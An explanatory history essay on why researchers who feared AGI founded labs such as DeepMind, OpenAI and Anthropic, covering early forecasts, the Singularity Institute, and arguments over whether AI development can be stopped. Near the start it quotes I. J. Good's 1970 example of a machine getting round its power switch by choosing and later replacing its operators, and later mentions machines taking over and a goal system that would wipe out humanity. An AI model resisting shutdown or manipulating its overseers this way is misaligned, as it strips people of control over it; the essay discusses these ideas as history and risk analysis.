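# The early history of AGI labs: why researchers who feared advanced AI decided to build it

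## What were the first labs that set out to build human-level AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Between 2000 and 2021, a few groups set out to build it, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of their founders thought AGI might be the most dangerous technology ever made, and they gave that danger as a reason to build it.

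The researchers who started the field of AI in the 1950s wanted machines that could think for themselves. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the following decades brought little progress toward that goal but a good deal on single tasks, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness and forecasting. The groups in this history returned to the original goal, and the earliest of them had very little money and almost no standing in the profession.

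Each lab has defined AGI a little differently. Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI and means AI that is far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. That condition is the hard one, because people can usually correct a weaker system after it goes wrong. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a history of such ideas, quotes an example the British mathematician I. J. Good gave in 1970. Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the machine's power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

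### The intelligence explosion

The idea that made AGI look like more than a useful product came mainly from I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

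Three years earlier, Good (1962) had made a simpler version of the argument, starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought anyone who could build that could build a machine with a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for a little more. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as clever as a man when people could already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be a poor bargain, but guessed that an ultraintelligent one would cost about twice as much.

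Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. His definition doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be at design, or how much harder each further improvement would be. If the difficulty grows faster than the skill, progress slows. The argument does establish that a machine able to do AI research would be an unusual invention, because it could speed up the development of its own successors.

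The documentary filmmaker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most people who quote the passage leave out two other things Good wrote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the line "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He saw the danger, but did not yet treat it as a reason to doubt that building the machine was urgent.

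### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

On 27 July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that planned to put Good's idea into practice. Yudkowsky used "singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The organisation is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it describes its founding goal in its own history as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI".

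Yudkowsky (1999) explained the urgency in *The Plan to Singularity*, before the institute existed. He expected nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, to produce weapons that could sterilise the Earth. He thought a smarter-than-human mind might prevent that, so it had to arrive first. He set 2010 as the deadline and preferred 2005. He planned to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He imagined one or two full-time developers at the start and a couple of dozen staff later. He thought an operation of that size could probably reach the goal, given unlimited time.

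In this first plan, AI was meant to save people from other threats, so the case for building it quickly was fairly simple. That case became much more complicated once Yudkowsky decided that AI might also kill everyone.

He had first assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. By 2001 he was working on what he called "Friendly AI", AI with benevolent goals, though at first he regarded it as a precaution. The institute still planned to build the AI itself. In an April 2001 announcement, preserved in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it said its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become "the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence".

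Some time after 2002, Yudkowsky stopped thinking of intelligence as a kind of wisdom. He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he came to see it as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, with no guarantee that people would like them. He then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species", turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

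MIRI dates its turn to alignment to the years 2000 to 2003. The tax filings suggest something more gradual. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the mission wording year by year:

- 2000 to 2006: to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".
- 2007 to 2009: to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and to foster a research community around it.
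- 2010 to 2012: to develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, and to improve humanity's odds of surviving future technology.
- 2013 to 2015: to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and to build one itself "as necessary".

The institute's first filing already used the word "Friendly", so its founders were never quite indifferent to what goals their machine would have. When they recognized the danger, they first stopped hurrying to build it, and over the next ten years building became a lower priority. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It had not got far in building AI anyway. It launched Flare, a programming language for the purpose, in July 2001 and cancelled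 it in 2003.

### A name for the aim

People who wanted to build human-level AI in those years had no agreed term for it. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned against the technology and described a coming arms race in which rival states would feel pressure to start a military build-up before the other side did. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that could be used in place of human intelligence in industry or war, but hardly anyone adopted it.

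The phrase came into use another way, through a book on approaches to human-level AI that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing with his colleague Cassio Pennachin around 2002. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to "strong AI", because philosophers already used that term for a claim about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to everyone else's work.

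Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, remembers it differently. He told an interviewer from Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the words together. The documents don't show which account is right. The draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the forthcoming book's title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", so for a while both titles were in use at once. Sources also disagree about the book's date. Goertzel has given it as 2005, while Yudkowsky, who wrote a chapter, dates the printed volume to 2007, which is also when IBM says Goertzel popularised the term.

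### A small circle, 2000 to 2012

People were skeptical enough of human-level AI that "Real AI" was too provocative for a title. Researchers had promised human-level machines before and had not delivered. Even Yudkowsky, in his 1999 plan, called matching human experts "the shiny sparkly minefield of AI". Around 2010, Goertzel estimated that a team of 33 could build a system with roughly a toddler's abilities for about $25 million over five years, but he could not find the money. A prospective donor who asked an AI expert at the local university was likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away.

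The subject was welcome in a few places. Goertzel and others met at a series of AGI conferences. The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006 and ran the event until selling it in 2012. In 2009, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning where the institute also found recruits. There were slight signs of outside interest. The third edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in December 2009 and was the first to mention Friendly AI.

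In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a staff member wrote that readers had asked several times whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. The staff member knew the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president, but liked the summit's attendees, many of whom thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. Two years later, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute.

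Several people in this circle later founded or funded AGI labs. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of gifts to the institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisors. Five years later, the investor Jaan Tallinn helped match another $125,000. Both were also early backers of DeepMind, Thiel through his firm Founders Fund. Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010. Timelines records that when Karnofsky and Tallinn began discussing the institute's work in 2011, Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, was also on the first phone call.

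### The labs by date

The dates below for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic come from R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*. The dates for Goertzel's projects come from his *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), and the date for Voss's company comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*.

- 1997, Webmind. Goertzel's first attempt at an AGI system, which ended in 2001. He followed it with Novamente (2001) and the open-source OpenCog (2008).
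- 2000, Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins meant to write a self-improving seed AI, and later turned to making such systems safe.
- 2002, Adaptive Artificial Intelligence. Voss started this company to build thinking machines.
- 2010, DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in September, with the mission to "solve intelligence".
- 2010, Vicarious. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix wanted software that thinks and learns like a human.
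- 2015, OpenAI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others launched it on 11 December as a nonprofit counterweight to Google.
- 2021, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI to develop advanced AI with safety built in from the start.

Of these labs, Webmind has the best claim to being first. At its peak, about 45 of its people worked on AGI research, more than the institute had planned to hire. DeepMind was the first to pursue human-level AI with backing from serious investors.

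### The argument for building

The founders of the later labs inherited a line of reasoning along with the vocabulary. The roboticist Hans Moravec made much of this argument in 1988, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that "we have very little choice" about rushing toward them, because only a more capable culture could survive the other disasters that are bound to come.

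Not everyone who expects AGI and fears it decides to build it. Good changed his mind late in life. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that the word "survival" in his old opening line should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He compared humanity to lemmings and offered no plan. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

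The people who went on to found the big labs concluded that they should build. The first two steps below make up the inevitability claim, that AGI will arrive whatever any one person, company or country decides. All four together are the argument for building:

1. AGI is coming, quite possibly within decades.
2. It cannot be stopped. If one developer holds back, another will go ahead.
3. Who builds it matters, because the aims and the caution of the first developers may settle how things go for everyone else.
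4. We would build it more carefully than whoever would otherwise get there first, and so we ought to build it.

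## Why did their founders expect human-level AI within decades?

The argument for building advanced AI starts from a forecast of when it will arrive. In December 2009, nine months before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote that human-level AI would probably arrive between 2025 and 2028. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sent two colleagues even bolder forecasts. Both explained their reasoning, and most of their dates have passed, so readers can check them.

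### The brain and the growth of computing

The simplest reason was the human brain. Legg told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, that human-level intelligence is obviously possible because it already exists. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, so physics allows general intelligence in a small, low-power object. But this doesn't establish when people will manage to build one. Birds had always shown that flight was possible, but nobody could have used them to predict that the aeroplane would arrive in 1903.

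Legg thought neuroscience was bringing human-level AI closer. In a December post, quoted at length in the blogger Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), he called the brain "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Part of it, he wrote, seemed to use temporal difference learning, a method computer scientists already used, in which a system keeps correcting its estimate of future reward as new evidence comes in. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to fill its role, whether or not neuroscientists had understood how the cortex worked.

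Al Fin thought that predicted dates for human-level AI such as 2020 or 2025 were likely to be wrong. He argued that human intelligence is not an algorithm, so researchers looking for the right algorithm had no working example to copy. He may be right about the brain, but his objection is weaker than it seems because a machine can do what a brain does by other means, as he partly conceded.

The dates came from projections of computing power. Legg told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He took from it the claim that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. If so, an algorithm that could use more and more of both would become increasingly valuable, and people would work hard to find one. Each better algorithm would then make more computers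 and data worth buying. Legg calculated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to start happening then.

Legg argued that more powerful computers would make it easier to find an intelligent program. Researchers could search a larger space of programs, and more of the programs in that space would be good enough because they could be wasteful and still work.

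### Legg's theory of intelligence

Legg had also done formal work on what a general intelligence would be. In his doctoral research he and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as the ability to do well across many different environments. They scored an agent by adding up its results:

intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg acknowledged to Patel the problems that no program can compute K in general and that K depends on which "reference machine" runs the programs, a choice the theory leaves open.

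Hutter had already described an ideal agent, called AIXI, that combines Solomonoff induction with a search through possible actions and a reward signal. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method that predicts the next item in a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but it suggested to Legg that the difficulty lay in prediction. He told Patel that if you had a superb sequence predictor, getting from there to a powerful general agent was "just sort of another step".

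By 2009 a cut-down version of AIXI, called MC-AIXI, could learn noughts and crosses and a simple Pac-Man without anyone programming in the best way to play. The theory made AGI look like a well-defined engineering problem, but it gave no figure for how much computing a useful approximation would need.

### The forecast of 2011

*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) records the last slide of a talk Legg gave at Birkbeck College in London on Halloween 2009. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations a second, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs, and some would get promising results and be given time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops.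 There would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning no reliable way to make the result safe.

Legg repeated his forecast each year. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving it unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal distribution suits a waiting time because a wait cannot be shorter than zero but can last decades longer than expected. The long tail of late dates makes the mean later than the mode, which is the single most likely date.

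Those two numbers fix the whole curve, once one chooses a starting point. What follows is a reconstruction, since Legg gave only the mode and the mean in that post. Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16. For a log-normal distribution with parameters μ and σ:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 13
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 16

Dividing the second line by the first gives e^(3σ²/2) = 16/13, or about 1.23. Taking logarithms gives σ² of about 0.138, so σ is about 0.37. Then μ is about 2.70, and the median, e^μ, is 14.9 years, which puts the even-odds date at about 2027. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645σ), about 1.84, gives a 90% range of 8.1 to 27.5 years, or roughly 2020 to 2039.

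The result is close to the 90% range Legg gave in 2009, which Al Fin reports as 2018 to 2036. It fits less well with what Legg told an interviewer, which was that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. The reconstructed curve gives only about a 2% chance by the end of 2018 and reaches 90% around 2036. Legg was evidently surer about the middle of his forecast than about its earliest and latest dates.

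Legg also predicted in the same post that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language. It would have learned nearly all of these abilities and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had separate systems that did each of these things. The first system that clearly resembled his description was DeepMind's Gato, a single network that handled text, images, video games and a robot arm, but not sound. It appeared in 2022, over two years later than he had predicted.

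### What other researchers expected

Legg's forecast was early even by the standards of people who went to AGI conferences. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a March 2009 survey of 21 people at AGI-09, the second conference on the subject. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the rest led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

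Respondents to the survey estimated when AI would pass four milestones: the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), the work of a third-grade schoolchild, Nobel-quality science, and superhuman intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median respondent put the chance of AI passing the Turing test at 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but they agreed on little else about the order. Some thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine doing science would not have to imitate human failings.

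The respondents also doubted that money would help much. They moved their predicted dates by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion a year in funding. (Some of the questionnaires said $1 billion, because of a typo.) Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several expected huge sums to slow it by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues thought these answers were sincere, since the respondents were the people who would have received the money.

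People who attend an AGI conference have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on, and AI Impacts notes that this probably selects for optimists. A mostly mainstream group of AI researchers was less optimistic when polled in 2006 at AI@50, a meeting for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never". *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a median estimate of 2050 from people at an Oxford conference, and describes them as a self-selected group.

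Agreement between such surveys is also weak evidence. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* suggests that it mostly reflects people talking to each other and hearing the same famous predictions. The summary also lists a 1972 poll with a median estimate of 50 years, or 2022. A sceptic in 2009 could fairly have said that forecasts always put human-level AI a few decades away.

Mainstream forecasts have since moved much closer to those of the conference-goers. In a 2023 survey of 1,714 researchers listed by AI Impacts, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier.

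### Sutskever's email of July 2017

Many people changed their minds because of the success of neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples how strong each connection should be. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. It got about 15% of the images wrong, against 26% for the next best entry. The idea was decades old, but the researchers now had a large set of labelled pictures and two graphics processors (GPUs), which trained the network in under a week.

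Sutskever only later concluded that hardware mattered most. In February 2016 he wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI could not yet build AI because it lacked key ideas, and that large computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less than top people.

Seventeen months later he had a different view. On 12 July 2017 he sent Musk and Greg Brockman an email headed "The business of building AGI", which came to light through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it in full. He argued that people think AI is hard because clever people have failed at it for so long, but that those people would have failed anyway if their computers were too slow. He thought the five years since 2012 suggested that neural networks had been the right idea all along.

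He then said that, as a rule of thumb, breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment runs longer than that, researchers cannot keep all the details in their heads and improve on it. If it runs shorter, they use a bigger model. The largest model a lab can train in about a week therefore limits what it can discover, and faster hardware raises that limit. Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years.

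The argument is weakest in its step from hardware to algorithms. Sutskever listed several ideas that were still missing, such as how to make a system curious or able to apply what it knows in an unfamiliar situation. He wrote that with enough hardware "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found", just as physicists would soon understand the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. But that history covered only about five years, and fast computers may be necessary for AGI without being enough. The email was also a request for resources. Sutskever asked for a cluster of 5,000 GPUs instead of 600 and estimated that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware, a sum that later sections compare with what the labs raised.

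### Scoring the predictions

Sutskever gave most of his predictions three years, so they fell due in July 2020.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | 2020 | Wrong. OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019 but often failed, and the company soon disbanded its robotics team. |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | 2020 | Right, about six years late. |
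| AIs consistently win programming competitions | 2020 | Late. AI did not beat the best human teams at a leading contest until 2025. |
| Convincing chatbots | 2020 | Nearly right. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. |
| No program passes the Turing test | 2020 | Right. |
| Hardware ten times faster each year | 2021–22 | Wrong by a wide margin. |
| Enough computing for a real chance of AGI overnight, then the right algorithm | 2021, then 2023–25 | Not by 2025. |

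The theorem prediction came true. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes several results from ten days in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for 167 years. Language models also passed five-minute versions of the Turing test in 2025, fifteen years earlier than the AGI-09 group's median date, though the surveyors had encouraged respondents to think of an hour-long test.

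Sutskever's rate would have made chips at least 10,000 times faster in four years. According to Nvidia's specifications, its leading AI chip became about eight times faster between 2017 and 2022, going from about 125 trillion operations a second to about 1,000 trillion. Labs made up much of the difference by buying far more chips and running them for longer. Training runs also grew longer than a week, with the largest language models taking weeks or months. Researchers could accept the wait partly because scaling laws measured in 2020 let them estimate from small runs how a large one would turn out.

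Sutskever's short-range predictions were also more accurate for games than for the physical world. In June 2017 he promised that OpenAI would master the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month, and its program beat a top professional in August. In July he expected the physical robot hand to solve the cube by September, but that took two more years. He also expected to "completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered to fool a neural network, by the end of August 2017. Researchers were still working on them years later.

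Legg's main forecast is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as AGI. He now separates "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional feats such as inventing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives the minimal kind even odds by 2028 and expects the full kind three to six years later. That is barely later than the forecast he made in 2011. His co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). If Hassabis is right, Legg's even-odds date will have been a year or two early, a remarkably small error for a forecast made before the ImageNet result.

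A stricter definition of AGI leads to a much later forecast. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be graded, describes an expert panel that defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050. Legg's reconstructed curve puts the chance of AGI arriving after 2050 below 1%.

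Some evidence favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. But 18 months is a short test, and Legg and Sutskever were never neutral forecasters, since they spent the following years trying to make their predictions come true.

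The forecasts were right about the importance of computing power, and so far they look roughly right about timing. They were much less reliable about which methods would lead to AGI. In June 2017 Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI". When agents compete against copies of themselves, each faces an opponent of its own strength, so in principle they can keep improving without limit. In his July email, he placed the final discovery in "a competitive multiagent simulation". Legg, too, had said that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a wide range of games and carry its understanding from one to another.

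Language models, by contrast, learned mainly by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of human writing, which is much closer to the sequence prediction in Legg's theory than to anything in Dota. Sutskever predicted in February 2018 that bigger language models would give surprising results, according to *Ilya Sutskever: Meta Learning and Self Play*, a set of notes on a lecture he gave at MIT. The notes are mostly about games and simulated agents, and the prediction comes from the question session.

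Some of the gaps Sutskever listed in 2017 remained after the change in approach. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that he still called the models' ability to generalise "inadequate". Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the game-playing systems, has returned, and Todd counts it among the four main drivers of recent progress. Labs now apply it to models that have already learned from text, whereas Sutskever had expected agents to learn most of what they needed by competing with one another.

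## Why did they think its development could not be stopped?

People who expect AGI and fear it could try to prevent it instead of building it, but the founders of the labs generally thought prevention was hopeless. Other writers had set out most of the reasons between 1993 and 2009, before any of the big labs existed.

### Vinge on bans

In March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event "the Singularity" and wrote that if it can happen, it will.

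Vernor Vinge thought work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that outlawing them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He used the same reasoning against building safety rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

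Vinge asserted that this competitive pressure was strong but didn't measure it, and the laws he had in mind came from novels. He was also less fatalistic than the passage on bans suggests. He allowed that machines might never "wake up", in which case hardware progress would level off. And he wrote that "we are the initiators" and can choose the starting conditions even if we can't prevent the event. The founders of the labs later took much the same position.

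### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

In *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for stopping. Joy (2000) feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and he thought it possible that an intelligent robot would be built by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

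Joy's model was the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally, reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to control, because ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied, and because companies were developing the technologies for profit. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside commercial laboratories, which would mean less privacy and less protection for trade secrets. He called this problem difficult but not unsolvable.

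Ray Kurzweil, whose book had helped persuade Shane Legg that AGI was coming, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He argued that nanotechnology came from a trend toward smaller parts in thousands of unrelated projects, so there was no single effort to shut down. A broad ban, he said, would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

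The two men were closer than this sounds, and disagreed mainly about how much to give up. Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. His objection is strong against a ban on computer science, but much weaker against a ban on training the largest AI models, which is hard to hide because it takes a building full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2000, though, nobody knew that AI would develop in this way.

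### Bostrom's conjecture

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Some countries would ignore a ban, and each might hold out for a bigger bribe before joining a treaty, even one that would benefit everyone. But he limited his doubts about a watertight ban to technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. He also thought people could change how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

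In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) called the general idea the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and knowledge improve elsewhere, until a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture could be false, because some capability might be too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might do science forever without developing it.

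This argument did not predict when AGI would arrive. Bostrom wrote that research funding choices could bring some capabilities sooner, and that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. He also pointed out that a traveller's position after one hour may be unpredictable even when everyone knows where she will be after five. In the same way, someone could be confident that AGI will come and have little idea whether it will take twenty years or two hundred.

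### Three different claims

"AGI is inevitable" can mean any of these:

1. AGI is possible.
2. Someone will build it eventually.
3. It will arrive on much the same date whatever we do.

The human brain is good evidence for the first claim. Vinge and Bostrom argued for the second. People often moved from the second to the third without noticing. Sam Altman did this in May 2015, when he told Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and immediately turned to who should build it first.

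The argument for building needs something close to the third claim, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a careful group has a probability q of reaching AGI first, and that the risk of catastrophe is lower by b if it does so instead of a rival. Suppose also that its entry brings AGI forward by d years, and that each year of extra preparation would have lowered the risk by r. Then joining in makes the world safer only if

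q × b > r × d

As an illustration, if the group has a one-in-four chance of winning and would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, the expected reduction is 2.5 points. If a year of preparation is worth one point, the group does more harm than good once d, the time by which it brings AGI forward, exceeds two and a half years. The third claim implies that d is roughly zero, so no preparation time is lost, but the second claim allows d to be decades.

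One can avoid this by arguing that delay has no value, so that r is zero or negative. Bostrom thought in 2002 that an early superintelligence would help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Others have argued that safety research works best on systems that are already nearly dangerous. But if that is right, careful people should hurry even when they have no rivals, which is not the argument the founders usually gave.

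A small group may be right that its own choice hardly matters, but wrong about the combined effect of everyone's choices. Ten labs that each bring AGI forward by six months could together bring it forward by years. So even if one group is right that "if we don't, someone else will," it doesn't follow that all the groups and governments together couldn't stop development.

### How good were the reasons?

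The size of the rewards is the best reason to expect AGI eventually. After the ImageNet result of 2012, Google, Microsoft and Baidu all bid for Geoffrey Hinton's three-person company, which they had reason to want whether or not they had read Vinge. But large rewards don't always produce quick results. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

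The claim that there were many competitors is weaker for the early years. Thousands of people worked on AI, but few were trying to build AGI, and those few, like Ben Goertzel, struggled to find money. A new AGI lab noticeably enlarged the field. By 2015 the big technology companies were spending heavily on neural networks, so the claim was much stronger when OpenAI started than when DeepMind did.

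Ideas are easy to copy, and so are finished models once someone leaks or publishes them. The computing power needed to train a frontier model is harder to reproduce. Up to 2021, the Dutch company ASML made all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured most of those chips, and Nvidia designed most of the ones used for AI. Bostrom had made this exception for large manufacturing plants. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which showed that a state could use this bottleneck, although smugglers have since got round the restrictions and Chinese firms make weaker chips of their own.

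In a passage that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that restraining the leading groups would only gain time unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Graphics processors are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he argued, so two years after one group can destroy the world, five others can. That is a good argument for the second claim, but it implies that the third is false.

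No world authority could enforce a ban, and rivalry with China makes agreement harder. However, China's government did not publish its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 until July 2017, after DeepMind and OpenAI had both started. Grace also argues that if the United States would slow down if it weren't for China, as the objection usually goes, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to accept.

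### Is it really a race?

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote her essay because people who worried about extinction seemed willing to try almost anything except slowing AI down. She thought they treated any temporary delay as worthless. A year's delay would give researchers time to work, and governments and public opinion can change a lot in a year.

She also doubted that the situation was an arms race in the game theory sense. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten. The table shows one player's average result.

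| Building destroys the world | Both hold back | You build alone | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Always | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

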